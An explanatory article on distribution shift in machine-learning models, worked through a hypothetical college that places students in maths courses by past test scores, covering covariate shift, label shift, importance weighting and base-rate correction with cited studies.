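# Distribution shift in deployed machine-learning systems, and the placing of students by past test scores

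## How a model built on past students places a new one

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model meets in use. Such models find patterns in records of past cases and use them to make predictions about new ones. A hospital fits a model to last year's patients and runs it on this year's, and banks and colleges do much the same with borrowers and students. The predictions can get worse, sometimes badly, when new cases stop resembling the old ones, but the model still reports them to the same number of decimal places. Researchers have studied the problem under many names. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) traces one of them, "dataset shift", to a 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues.

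Course placement is a small-scale example of the problem. A college has to decide whether a new student starts in the standard maths course or in a remedial one, which prepares students for the standard course and earns no credit towards a degree. The college can't observe in advance how the student will do, but it can use similarity placement, which means looking up how earlier students with similar scores did and assuming that the new one will do about as well.

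### Where scores decide the course

American colleges, including those with open admissions, give admitted students placement tests, mostly in maths, reading and writing (Camara, Liu and Mattern, 2025, *Assessment for Admission, Placement, and Outcomes in Higher Education*). At least 71% of US institutions placed students by test score, according to figures from around 2010 to 2012 cited in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024). Typically, the college picks a cut score on a commercial test such as the College Board's ACCUPLACER. Students above it go into the college-level course and students below it go into a remedial one. In 2011–12, 68% of first- and second-year students at two-year colleges had taken a remedial course.

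Placement by test alone has since become less common. By 2023, nearly three-quarters of broad-access colleges used some form of "multiple measures", which add high-school grades and other information to the test score. *Strategies for Scaling Multiple Measures Assessment* (Sarica, 2025) attributes part of the change to the pandemic, which made in-person testing impractical. *Revealing Readiness* (Cullinan, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes many states and colleges as still moving to multiple measures.

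Since 2010–11 Wake County, North Carolina, has recommended pupils for accelerated maths if their earlier test scores predict at least a 70% chance of passing an algebra exam. According to *Objective course placement and college readiness* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2017), the district adopted the rule because only 30% of its eighth graders were taking algebra, and those who were did not reflect the district's make-up. Its leaders also thought they could use the predictions to find able pupils whom teachers had missed when using their own discretion. The district's *Middle School Mathematics Placement Guidelines 2025-2026* keep the 70% threshold, but a pupil can also qualify with a high mark on the state test, and a parent or teacher can ask for a waiver.

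### Features, labels and distances

A placement model needs features and a label for each past student. Features are the recorded facts used to make the prediction, such as a test score, and the label is the outcome to predict. Bergman and colleagues ran their experiment with 12,526 students at seven community colleges in New York State. Their features included ACCUPLACER scores, high-school grade average, type of diploma and years since leaving school. Their label was whether the student earned a C or better in the first college-level course.

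People choose the label, and they can change it while the rule built on it appears to stay the same. In Wake County, 70% originally meant a 70% chance of reaching Level III, out of four levels, on the state's Algebra I exam. It now means a 70% chance of reaching Level 4 or higher on the exam for a newer course, Math 1.

Computer scientists call the simplest form of similarity placement a nearest-neighbour method. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea back about a thousand years to Alhazen's *Book of Optics*, which used it to explain how people recognise objects by sight. Mathematical analysis of the method began with Fix and Hodges in 1951.

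Suppose a new student scores 61 in maths and 70 in reading. The college first measures how far this pair of scores is from every pair in its records. A past student with 64 and 66 differs by 3 and 4 points, so the straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. One with 66 and 82 is at distance √(5² + 12²) = 13. The college then takes the k closest past students, say the closest 20, and averages their labels, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If 13 of the 20 passed, the new student's estimated chance of passing is 13/20, or 65%. Finally, the college compares this estimate with a cut-off. A cut-off of 60% would place the student in the standard course, while a cut-off of 70% would place them in the remedial one.

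A variant that *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes uses every past case within a fixed distance, however many there are.

Placements under this procedure depend heavily on two choices. The first is k, the number of past students compared with the new one. Setting k to the size of the whole record gives every new student the same estimate, the overall pass rate. If k is 1, the estimate depends on how a single past student happened to do. The second choice is how to measure nearness, such as whether a ten-point gap in reading should count as much as a ten-point gap in maths when placing students in a maths course. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of features or distance can make prediction impossible. They also credit the method with a real advantage, that the neighbours themselves serve as evidence. A student who disputes a placement can ask to see the 20 cases behind it.

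Few institutions use the nearest-neighbour method literally. Bergman and colleagues used a regression, a formula that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The software company SAS also uses one to produce Wake County's probabilities. SAS's *Projection Palooza* (2024), a set of training slides for schools in Virginia, shows the inputs: the pupil's own test history, the test histories of the previous year's cohort, and the scores that cohort later got. The formula yields a projected score, and a bell curve around that score gives the chance of clearing a chosen benchmark. SAS requires at least three earlier scores per pupil. Because nobody knows which school the pupil will attend, the projection usually assumes an average one. A regression uses data from all past students at once, while the nearest-neighbour method uses data from a few, but both base their predictions on how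 earlier students with similar scores did.

### One college, 1,000 students

A hypothetical college once let all 1,000 of its entrants into the standard maths course, whatever their scores. Unlike most real colleges, it therefore has results for students across the full range of scores. It sorts scores into three bands and treats all students in a band as equally similar to one another. It now places a new student in the standard course if at least 60% of past students in the same band passed.

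| Score band | Entrants | Passed | Failed | Pass rate | Placement under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 120 | 180 | 40% | Remedial |
| Middle | 400 | 260 | 140 | 65% | Standard |
| High | 300 | 255 | 45 | 85% | Standard |
| All | 1,000 | 635 | 365 | 63.5% | |

Placing a student in the standard course amounts to forecasting a pass, and placing one in the remedial course amounts to forecasting a fail. Applied to the old cohort, the rule is right about the 180 Low scorers who failed, the 260 Middle scorers who passed and the 255 High scorers who passed, or 695 of 1,000 students (69.5%). Forecasting a pass for everybody would have been right 63.5% of the time, so using the scores improves accuracy by six percentage points. No rule that uses only these three bands can do better on this cohort, because this one already forecasts the more common outcome in each band.

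The other 305 forecasts are wrong in two ways. The rule would send the 120 Low scorers who passed to a remedial course they did not need. This is under-placement, putting a student in a lower course than the student could pass. Over-placement, putting a student in a course the student is unlikely to pass, is harder to count. The rule admits 185 students who failed, 140 from the Middle band and 45 from the High, but the table does not show which of them never had much chance, whatever their band's average, and which had a good chance but a bad term.

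The 69.5% figure counts all 305 errors equally, though some are probably worse than others. Under-placed students pay tuition for courses that bring them no closer to a degree. MDRC's *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* brings together two studies of 29,999 students at 12 community colleges, which compared test-only placement with multiple measures. CAPR, the research centre that ran the trials, reports in its summary, *Expanding the Adoption of Multiple Measures Assessment and Building the Research Base*, that students whom the newer system moved up past a remedial course did better than they otherwise would have, and students whom it moved down into one did worse. This is an argument for a lower cut-off, at least for students near it. The colleges that worked with Bergman and colleagues instead chose cut-offs that would keep the course's pass rate where it had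 been.

### What a test on the same cohort can catch

The college trains a model by fitting it to cases whose labels it already has, then tests it on other labeled cases held out of training. The test is meant to catch overfitting, where a model reproduces chance details of its training records along with the patterns.

The invented college could easily overfit. Suppose it abandoned the bands, recorded scores finely enough that no two students tied, and set k to 1. The rule would be right for 100% of its training records, since each past student's nearest neighbour is that same student. On held-out students from the same cohort, it would be right about 60% of the time if the chance of passing is uniform within each band, which is worse than letting everyone in. (Two Low scorers share an outcome with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52; the figures for the Middle and High bands are 0.545 and 0.745.)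 The result is consistent with Cover and Hart's 1967 theorem that, given enough data, the one-neighbour rule's error rate is at most twice the lowest achievable, since the two rates here are about 40% and 30.5%.

The three-band rule does not have this weakness, because it estimates only three pass rates, each from at least 300 students. Its score on held-out students would be near 69.5%. But that score would not show how well the rule will work next year, because the held-out students sat the same entrance test in the same season as the training students, came from the same schools and took the same course from the same teachers.

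To apply the 69.5% to new entrants, the college has to assume that old and new students are independent draws from the same distribution, as if every cohort came from one large pool. González, Moreo and Sebastiani observe in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) that most of machine learning rests on this assumption. Distribution shift is the failure of the assumption. It is a separate problem from overfitting, and either can ruin a model without the other.

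An experiment can separate overfitting from shift by testing each model twice. Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, did this with software that predicts whether a pupil will get the next exercise right. Using records from five school years, 2019–20 to 2023–24, they trained each model on a sample of 50,000 assignments and tested it on other samples from the same year and from later years. Overfitting would already show in the same-year result, so any further loss points to shift. Every model did worse on later years, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The steadiest model, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, lost roughly 0.03, and the largest, with over 12 million, lost roughly 0.17.

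Bergman and colleagues took an easier precaution. They fitted their formulas to earlier cohorts and checked them on the most recent one, so they could detect at least a year's worth of change.

### Three ways for new students to differ

Write X for a student's score band and Y for the outcome, pass or fail. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the share of students with each combination of the two. At the invented college, 12% of entrants scored Low and passed, 4.5% scored High and failed, and so on through six combinations. There are two ways to build these shares by multiplication:

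P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The vertical bar means "given". Of all entrants, 30% scored Low and 40% of those passed, so the share who scored Low and passed is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. Starting from outcomes gives the same share, because 63.5% of entrants passed and 18.9% of those had scored Low (0.635 × 0.189 = 0.12).

Distribution shift is a change in P(X,Y), and its main kinds are named for the factor that changed. In covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for a feature), P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, more Low scorers arrive, but 40% of Low scorers still pass. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a smaller share of entrants pass, but the scores of those who pass are still spread 18.9% Low, 40.9% Middle and 40.2% High, and the spread among those who fail is also unchanged. Concept shift, also called concept drift,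 is a change in P(Y|X). For example, the college gets as many Low scorers as before, but the share of them who pass changes from 40% to 30% or 55%.

Some restriction of this sort is necessary. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a case in which all cats become dogs overnight and all dogs become cats, but the photographs stay the same, so no one could detect the change from the photographs alone.

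The kinds of shift overlap more than their formulas suggest. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) equals P(Y) × P(X|Y) / P(X), so label shift normally changes the pass rate within each band as well. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate the kinds by cause. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the features cause the label, and label shift for problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Placement fits neither description well, because the score and the pass both come largely from what the student knows, rather than one causing the other. González and colleagues add a case where covariate shift and label shift coincide. If every student above some score passed and every student below it failed, a change in the share of passes would satisfy both definitions.

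Sources differ in the names they give these shifts, and sometimes in how they define them. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change and global drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a definition of covariate shift under which P(Y|X) changes, whereas the usual definition holds it fixed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. Under that condition P(Y) can change only if P(X) does, so most other authors would call this covariate shift.

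The distinction is hardest to draw, and matters most, before the new students have any results. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, one cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift using data alone. Suppose the invented college's next intake is 34% Low, 40% Middle and 26% High. If this is covariate shift, the old pass rates still hold in each band, and about 62% of the intake would pass the standard course. If it is label shift, which could produce the same scores, only 50% would pass.

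## Covariate shift: a different mix of students arrives

Suppose a neighbouring college closes and the invented college takes in many of the students who would have gone there. Its next 1,000 entrants include 500 Low scorers, up from 300, and 150 High scorers, down from 300. The test, the course and the teachers stay the same, and a student with a given score is as likely to pass as before. This is covariate shift. If "old" marks the cohort in the training data and "new" the one that has just arrived, P_new(X) differs from P_old(X), but P(Y|X) is the same for both.

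| Score band | Old entrants | New entrants | Pass rate, both cohorts | New entrants who would pass | Correct forecasts, new cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 500 | 40% | 200 | 300 |
| Middle | 400 | 350 | 65% | 227.5 | 227.5 |
| High | 300 | 150 | 85% | 127.5 | 127.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 555 | 655 |

If everyone took the standard course, 55.5% of the new cohort would pass, against 63.5% of the old one. The rule's accuracy also falls, from 69.5% to 65.5%, because the rule is right about 85% of High scorers but only 60% of Low scorers, and the college now has fewer High scorers and more Low ones. Every placement still matches the cut-off, because the rule compares a band's pass rate with 60% and neither number has changed.

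A college that looked only at accuracy might scrap a sound rule. The rule has become more useful compared with forecasting a pass for everybody. That forecast would now be right only 55.5% of the time, so using the scores adds ten percentage points, up from six.

Because of the shift, the college now needs 500 remedial places instead of 300, and it under-places 200 students who could have passed, up from 120. If it considered the total number of under-placed students when it chose the 60% cut-off, it has a reason to reconsider that cut-off.

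### Making old records stand in for new students

The college can calculate the 65.5% before any new student sits an exam, using only the old cohort's results and the new cohort's scores. The method is called importance weighting. Shimodaira (2000) analysed it for covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* and linked it to an existing technique in sample surveys.

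Let g(x,y) be whatever the college wants to average, for instance 1 when the rule's forecast is right and 0 when it is wrong. The average over the new cohort is the sum, over all combinations of score and outcome, of

P_new(x) × P(y|x) × g(x,y)

Multiplying and dividing by P_old(x) leaves each term unchanged:

[P_new(x) / P_old(x)] × P_old(x) × P(y|x) × g(x,y)

P_old(x) × P(y|x) is the old joint distribution, so the sum is an average over the old records, with each record multiplied by w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x). This ratio, called the importance weight, measures how much more common a kind of case is in the new data than in the training data. The derivation relies on covariate shift only when it uses the same P(y|x) for both cohorts.

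The weights are 0.50/0.30 = 1.67 for Low scorers, 0.35/0.40 = 0.875 for Middle scorers and 0.15/0.30 = 0.5 for High scorers. In the old cohort, the rule was right about 180 Low, 260 Middle and 255 High scorers. Multiplying these counts by the weights gives 300, 227.5 and 127.5, a total of 655 out of 1,000, or 65.5%. Weighting the old passes in the same way gives a pass rate of 55.5%.

This estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 equally weighted records, because luck has more influence when some students count for more than others. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, cite a popular rule of thumb for the loss. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

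n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The college's weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,215, so n_eff is 1,000,000/1,215, or about 823, a modest loss from 1,000 records. The loss would be far greater if Low scorers had been rare. With 20 Low, 480 Middle and 500 High scorers in the old cohort, each Low scorer would have a weight of 25, and n_eff would be only about 78. A single Low scorer who failed because of flu would then lower the estimated pass rate by 2.5 percentage points.

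Ignoring the shift can do more harm. Tibshirani and colleagues tested a method that gives each prediction a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. On a dataset of airfoil measurements, the range contained the true value for 90.2% of test cases with the same mix as the training data. When they drew the test cases unevenly, the figure fell to 82.2%.

### Estimating the weights

Real colleges rarely have three tidy bands. With a dozen features, almost every student has a unique combination, so counting the students in each group no longer works. One could estimate the two distributions separately and divide one by the other, but Huang, Smola and colleagues point out in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* that small errors in the denominator can produce very large weights.

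A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell old students from new ones. Suppose the college pools its 1,000 old and 1,000 new students. Of the 800 Low scorers in the pool, 500 are new, so a good classifier gives a Low scorer a 62.5% chance of being new. The odds are 62.5/37.5 = 1.67, the same as the weight found by counting. By Bayes' rule this holds for any set of features, except that cohorts of unequal size multiply all the odds by a common factor, which cancels when the college divides by the total weight. The classifier never sees whether anyone passed. (Some tests for a changed mix use the same comparison.)

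Huang and colleagues proposed a different method, kernel mean matching, which weights the old cohort so that its averages match the new cohort's. In the three-band example, these averages are the shares of students in each band. The Low share has to rise from 30% to 50%, so each Low student again gets a weight of 1.67. With continuous scores, matching the average score is not enough, since two very different cohorts can have the same average. The method therefore matches the averages of a huge family of functions of the features. A kernel, a formula for how similar two cases are, makes this practical. The computer then finds the weights that leave the smallest mismatch, keeping each weight between zero and a ceiling B and the average weight close to 1.

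With unlimited data and a rich enough kernel, the answer is exactly P_new(x)/P_old(x). With m old records, the error bound that Huang and colleagues derive contains the term B²/m, where B is the largest weight. If B doubles, the college needs four times as many old records to keep that term the same.

They tested the method on standard datasets with deliberately biased samples of the training cases. In a breast-cancer dataset of 699 cases, for example, they kept each case with probability 0.8 if its value on some feature was high and 0.2 otherwise. Kernel mean matching beat using no weights in all 23 benchmark experiments and was the most accurate method in 13. In some, it even beat weights computed from the true sampling probabilities.

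Both methods need the old and the new students' features in one place. That is easy for a college using its own records and harder for one that has bought a model trained elsewhere. Yao, Cortez and Yu (2025), in *Towards Fair and Privacy-Aware Transfer Learning for Educational Predictive Modeling*, note that US privacy law restricts how institutions share student records with each other. Models they moved between colleges without adjustment performed worse.

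### New students with no predecessors

Weighting can only change how much each of a college's existing records counts. If the new cohort contains a kind of student that could never have appeared in the old one, P_old(x) is zero and the weight is undefined because it divides by zero. Importance weighting therefore needs a second assumption, called overlap or positivity, that every kind of student in the new cohort had some chance of appearing in the old one.

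Suppose nobody in the old cohort scored below 40 in maths, and a new student scores 15. The nearest-neighbour method still finds 20 nearest neighbours. They might all have scored between 40 and 43, with a pass rate of 30%, in which case the method estimates a 30% chance of passing for the new student, and would do the same for a student who scored 5. A regression would extend its slope instead. If its estimate falls by one percentage point for each mark lower, it gives the student with 15 marks a 5% chance of passing and the student with 5 marks a chance of minus 5%. A formula that keeps its answers between 0 and 100% avoids negative chances but has no more evidence behind it. Both methods are extrapolating, which means making predictions outside the range of the data. The variant that uses only past students within a fixed distance would find nobody, so the college would at least know that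 it had no basis for a placement.

Grouping scores into bands can make covariate shift look like concept shift. Suppose 30% of students in the lower half of the Low band pass, and 50% in the upper half. The old cohort had 150 students in each half, so 40% of the band passed. If 400 of the 500 new students in the band are in the lower half, only 34% of the band will pass, even though a student with any given score is as likely to pass as before.

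A classifier trained to separate old from new students also gives a check on overlap. It estimates the chance that a case comes from the old data, which Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025) call the "overlap score" in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*. Many scores close to 0 or 1 suggest that the two groups have little in common. The researchers advise practitioners to consider then predicting only where overlap is adequate. A college that followed this advice would have to place the remaining students some other way, perhaps by interview.

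A small overlap between past and new students is more common than no overlap, and it produces very large weights. Much of the theory assumes that the weights have an upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates that don't need this assumption, but no estimate can supply outcomes for students nobody has observed.

### Models too simple to be right everywhere

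In the three-band example, weighting corrects the college's accuracy estimate but does not change any placements. All records in a band have the same weight, so the weighted pass rate for Low scorers is still 40%. The rule uses a separate pass rate for each band, and all three rates can be correct whatever the mix of students.

If a model has too few parameters to fit the true pass rates, its errors depend on the mix of students it is trained on. In the extreme case, the nearest-neighbour method with k set to the number of students in the record predicts the overall pass rate for everyone. Trained on the old cohort, it estimates 63.5% and places everyone in the standard course. With importance weights, it estimates 55.5% and places everyone in the remedial course.

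Huang and colleagues give a less extreme example, taken from Shimodaira. The true relationship is a curve, y = x³ − x, which falls through the middle and climbs steeply on the right. The old data centre on x = 0.5, with many points on the climb, and the new data cluster around x = 0, where the curve falls. The model is a straight line, and the best-fitting line has a slope of +0.5 for the old data and −0.73 for the new. An unweighted fit to the old data therefore slopes the wrong way for the new data, although the curve is the same for both. Weighting the old points brings the line much closer to the best one for the new data.

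Shimodaira proved the general result for large samples. If the model is too simple to express the truth, the ratio P_new/P_old is the best weight. If the model can express it, unweighted fitting is best, because every record is then informative about the same correct formula and downweighting some of them wastes data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, showed that with finite samples, unweighted fitting of a model with the right form is optimal up to a constant factor, so no other algorithm can do much better. The error still depends on the shift and is larger when the new cases lie where the old records carry little information.

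So the choice depends on whether the model is close enough to the truth, which nobody knows for certain. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are large enough to be approximately right, which would make weighting less and less necessary. But they also acknowledge that Ma and colleagues proved unweighted fitting is not the best choice for one broad family of flexible models. Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) reported that, in experiments, kernel mean matching helped most, and most consistently, when the model was simpler than the data warranted.

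### Missing test scores in Belgium

Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues tried weighting on data from real students. In 2015, students across Belgium took the maths and reading tests of PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, but only Flemish schools took part in its optional financial-literacy test. The data contained financial-literacy scores for 5,675 students in Flanders and none for 3,976 students in Wallonia. The researchers trained a model on the Flemish students and used it to predict the missing scores from features including maths and reading scores, study track, home language, parents' education and school characteristics. The mix of students differed between the regions, with Flemish students scoring higher in maths and coming from slightly wealthier homes.

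The model, BART, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The researchers fitted a classifier to tell the two regions' students apart, then weighted each Flemish student by the estimated odds of being Walloon. They used only features that also helped to predict the score, because a feature that separates the regions but has little to do with the score would have made the weights more extreme for no benefit.

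Nobody could check the predicted financial-literacy scores against real ones, so the researchers repeated the exercise for maths and reading, where they had real scores for both regions. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for Walloon students, in PISA points. The OECD estimates that 40 points is about a year of schooling.

| How the model was trained | Error in maths | Error in reading |
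|---|---|---|
| On Flemish students, unweighted | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| On Flemish students, weighted | 52.4 | 57.9 |
| On Walloon students | 43.4 | 47.6 |

Weighting made the predictions slightly worse in maths and clearly worse in reading. Neither trimming the extreme weights nor compressing the features reversed the result. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues mainly blame the weights. The classifier gave most Flemish students a high probability of being Flemish, so those students got tiny weights and in effect dropped out of the training data. For financial literacy, weighting barely changed the predicted Walloon average, from 516.7 to 517.9, but cut the lowest individual prediction from 159 to 58.

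They conclude that covariate shift was probably not a severe problem here, but the bottom row of the table suggests that something else was. A model trained on Walloon students beat the Flemish-trained one by eight points in maths, despite having fewer students to learn from, and weighting closed none of that gap. If the regions had differed only in their mix of students, a flexible model with good overlap should have lost little by being trained in Flanders. Perhaps students with the same background score differently in the two school systems. That would be concept shift, which importance weights on the features cannot correct.

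The researchers also simulated data in which covariate shift was the only difficulty. Each training set had 200 cases. The unweighted model did better on average when a half or a quarter of those cases came from the same mix as the new cases, and the weighted model did better only when none did. This fits with the simulations in *When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025), where covariate shift alone made no significant difference to performance.

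### When weighting helps, and how much to use

Weighting did help in another study of students. Luzan and Brooks (2024), in *Evaluation of the Instance Weighting Strategy for Transfer Learning*, weighted the training data of a model from one higher-education institution to resemble the data of another. The model then fit the second institution better, both overall and for every demographic group they considered. The Belgian result therefore does not show that weighting is ineffective in general. A larger shift or a simpler model could explain the difference.

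Which features have shifted also matters. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows, within one model, that ignoring a shift relevant to the outcome biases the predictions, while weighting for an irrelevant shift only adds error. If new entrants live further from campus than old ones did, and distance has no bearing on whether students pass maths, a college that weights by distance effectively discards some of its data.

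Weighting may also improve a model's probabilities without improving its rankings. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied surgical patients at six hospitals. They weighted the training patients to match the spread of risk reported in a meta-analysis, so their method was not purely a correction for covariate shift. In most settings it improved calibration, the agreement between predicted chances and observed frequencies, but hardly affected the models' ranking of patients. Better calibration would help a college that compares each student's chance with a fixed 60% more than one that fills a set number of places from the top of a list.

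A college can also apply the weights partially. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, work with an older method that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. With a power of 0.5, the invented college's weights move towards 1, to 1.29, 0.94 and 0.71, and the effective sample size rises from 823 to about 948. This makes the estimate steadier than full weighting does, but leaves some bias. The estimated pass rate is 59.4%, about halfway between the old cohort's 63.5% and the correct 55.5%.

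The best power depends on how large the shift is, how noisy the outcomes are and how wrong the model is, so Zhang and colleagues average the predictions from several powers. In their simulations, using no weights worked well when records were few and outcomes noisy, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell. They also predicted birth weights in the United States in 2024 from samples of 50 to 200 births in 2016, using a linear model with about twenty features. At every sample size, full weighting did worse than no weighting, and averaging over several powers did better than either.

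## Label shift: the share of students who are ready changes

Suppose the invented college still draws on the same schools, but those schools have been short of maths teachers for two years. A student counts as ready if they would pass the standard course. In the old cohort 63.5% of entrants were ready, and in the new one only 40% are, a fall in preparation like the one at the University of California, San Diego. Within each group, ready and unready, scores are distributed as they were before. This is label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. P(Y), the share of a whole group that has a given outcome, is also called the base rate.

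The old records supply P(X|Y). Of the 635 students who passed, 18.9% had scored Low, and of the 365 who failed, 49.3% had. With 40% of entrants ready, Bayes' rule gives the new pass rate for Low scorers:

P_new(pass | Low) = (0.40 × 0.189) / (0.40 × 0.189 + 0.60 × 0.493) ≈ 0.20

The same calculation for the other bands fills in the table, where rounding leaves some totals off by one.

| Score band | Old entrants | New entrants | New, ready | New, not ready | Old pass rate | New pass rate |
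|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 371 | 76 | 296 | 40% | 20% |
| Middle | 400 | 394 | 164 | 230 | 65% | 42% |
| High | 300 | 235 | 161 | 74 | 85% | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 63.5% | 40% |

The old rule still sends Middle scorers to the standard course because their pass rate in its records is 65%. Their chance of passing is now 42%, so the rule places the whole band too high. Its accuracy falls from 69.5% to about 62%, only slightly better than the 60% the college would get by predicting that everyone will fail.

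A college would see little sign of the change from the scores alone. The Low band has grown from 30% to 37% of entrants, and the High band has shrunk from 30% to 23%. If the college mistook this for covariate shift, it would expect about 60% of the new cohort to pass the standard course, but only 40% would.

### Which way the cause runs

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, offer a way to choose. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect does not depend on how common each cause is. If the causes become more or less common, there is no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

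This is a reason to classify problems by the direction of cause, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues do. The mechanism is P(Y|X) when the features cause the label and P(X|Y) when the label causes the features. It should stay the same while the causes become more or less common. Schölkopf and colleagues give handwriting recognition as an example of the second case, since the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image the model has to read. Medicine has many such cases. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out that a cough is a weak sign of pneumonia in normal times but can be a much stronger one in an epidemic, although pneumonia produces the same symptoms throughout.

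A placement score is like a symptom in that it is an effect of an underlying condition, here what the student knows. Learning algebra raises a student's score, but a student whose score rises through a few lucky guesses hasn't learned any algebra. Label shift is therefore the more natural assumption if schools start to prepare their pupils less well.

Label shift is still an approximation here, because readiness is only a proxy for passing, and a student who was ready in September can fail because of illness or a bad teacher. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no hidden factor affects both cause and effect. Lipton and colleagues accept that neither kind of shift holds exactly when such a factor exists, but they think label shift can still be a good approximation.

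Other features may instead influence the outcome. Long hours of paid work, for example, plausibly lower a student's chance of passing, so an intake with more working students looks like covariate shift. A model that uses both working hours and test scores fits neither assumption neatly. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) loosens the standard assumption by letting the base rate change differently in different groups. This would suit a college where readiness had fallen among recent school-leavers and risen among older entrants. If the two changes cancelled out, a method that estimates a single base rate for the whole intake would detect no change.

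### Estimating the base rate without new results

The college has the new students' scores but won't have their pass rates until the end of term. Meanwhile, it can use its placement rule to estimate the share of students who are ready.

On the old records, the rule forecast a pass for 515 of the 635 ready students (81.1%) and for 185 of the 365 unready ones (50.7%). Under label shift these two rates stay the same, because each group's scores are spread as before. If b is the new base rate, the share of entrants for whom the rule forecasts a pass must be

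0.811 × b + 0.507 × (1 − b)

The rule now forecasts a pass for 62.9% of the cohort. Solving for b gives

b = (0.629 − 0.507) / (0.811 − 0.507) ≈ 0.40

The raw share of students forecast to pass would have misled the college about the drop in readiness. That share fell by only 7.1 percentage points, from 70% to 62.9%, while the share of students who were ready fell by 23.5 points, because the rule forecasts a pass for so many unready students.

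Lipton and colleagues call this method black box shift estimation because it needs a model's forecasts but no knowledge of how the model works. With more than two outcomes, there is one equation per outcome, and the rates come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model forecasts each outcome for each true outcome. The training data must contain every outcome that occurs in the new data. Lipton and colleagues credit epidemiologists with an earlier version from 1966. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) traces another version, called "adjusted classify and count", to 2008.

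The method also allows a partial check on the label-shift assumption. If the assumption is right, reweighting the old ready and unready students to the estimated base rate should reproduce the whole mix of new scores. The intake that followed the neighbouring college's closure had 500 Low scorers, 350 Middle and 150 High. The rule forecasts a pass for 50% of them, which gives an estimated base rate of about minus 2%. Under label shift, even a cohort with no ready students would have only 49.3% Low scorers, so label shift alone cannot easily explain this intake. Passing the check would not establish label shift, because covariate shift is compatible with any mix of scores.

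### Correcting the chances and the placements

Once the college has a base rate, it can correct each student's predicted chance without refitting the model. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula. If p is the old chance of passing, the new one is

p_new = r₁p / [r₁p + r₀(1 − p)]

Here r₁ is the new share of ready students divided by the old one, 0.40/0.635 = 0.63, and r₀ is the same ratio for unready students, 0.60/0.365 = 1.64. These ratios are importance weights attached to outcomes instead of scores. For a Middle scorer, r₁p is 0.63 × 0.65 = 0.41 and r₀(1 − p) is 1.64 × 0.35 = 0.575, so the new chance of being ready is 0.41/0.985, or about 42%.

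The formula multiplies every student's odds of passing by the same number, 0.63/1.64 = 0.38. The order of the students therefore stays the same, so the correction matters only to a college with a fixed cut-off. Such a college could get the same placements by keeping the old chances and raising the cut-off from 60% to about 80%.

After the correction, only High scorers go into the standard course, and the rule's accuracy rises from 62% to 68.7%. The number of students who take the standard course and fail it drops from 304 to 74, but the number of ready students sent to a remedial course rises from 76 to 239. A college that considers under-placement the worse error might reasonably lower its cut-off at the same time. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, similarly treats recalibration, the decision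 rule and performance assessment as separate tasks when a base rate changes.

### Finding the base rate by repeated correction

Saerens and colleagues estimate the base rate with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation, which uses each student's predicted chance of being ready instead of a yes-or-no forecast.

The college starts with the old chances of 40%, 65% and 85%, which average 60.4% over the new cohort. It uses this average as its first guess at the new base rate, and the correction formula then lowers the three chances to 37%, 62% and 83%. These average 57.6%, which becomes the next guess. The following guesses are 55.2% and 53.1%, and they eventually settle at 40%, where the average of the corrected chances equals the base rate used to correct them.

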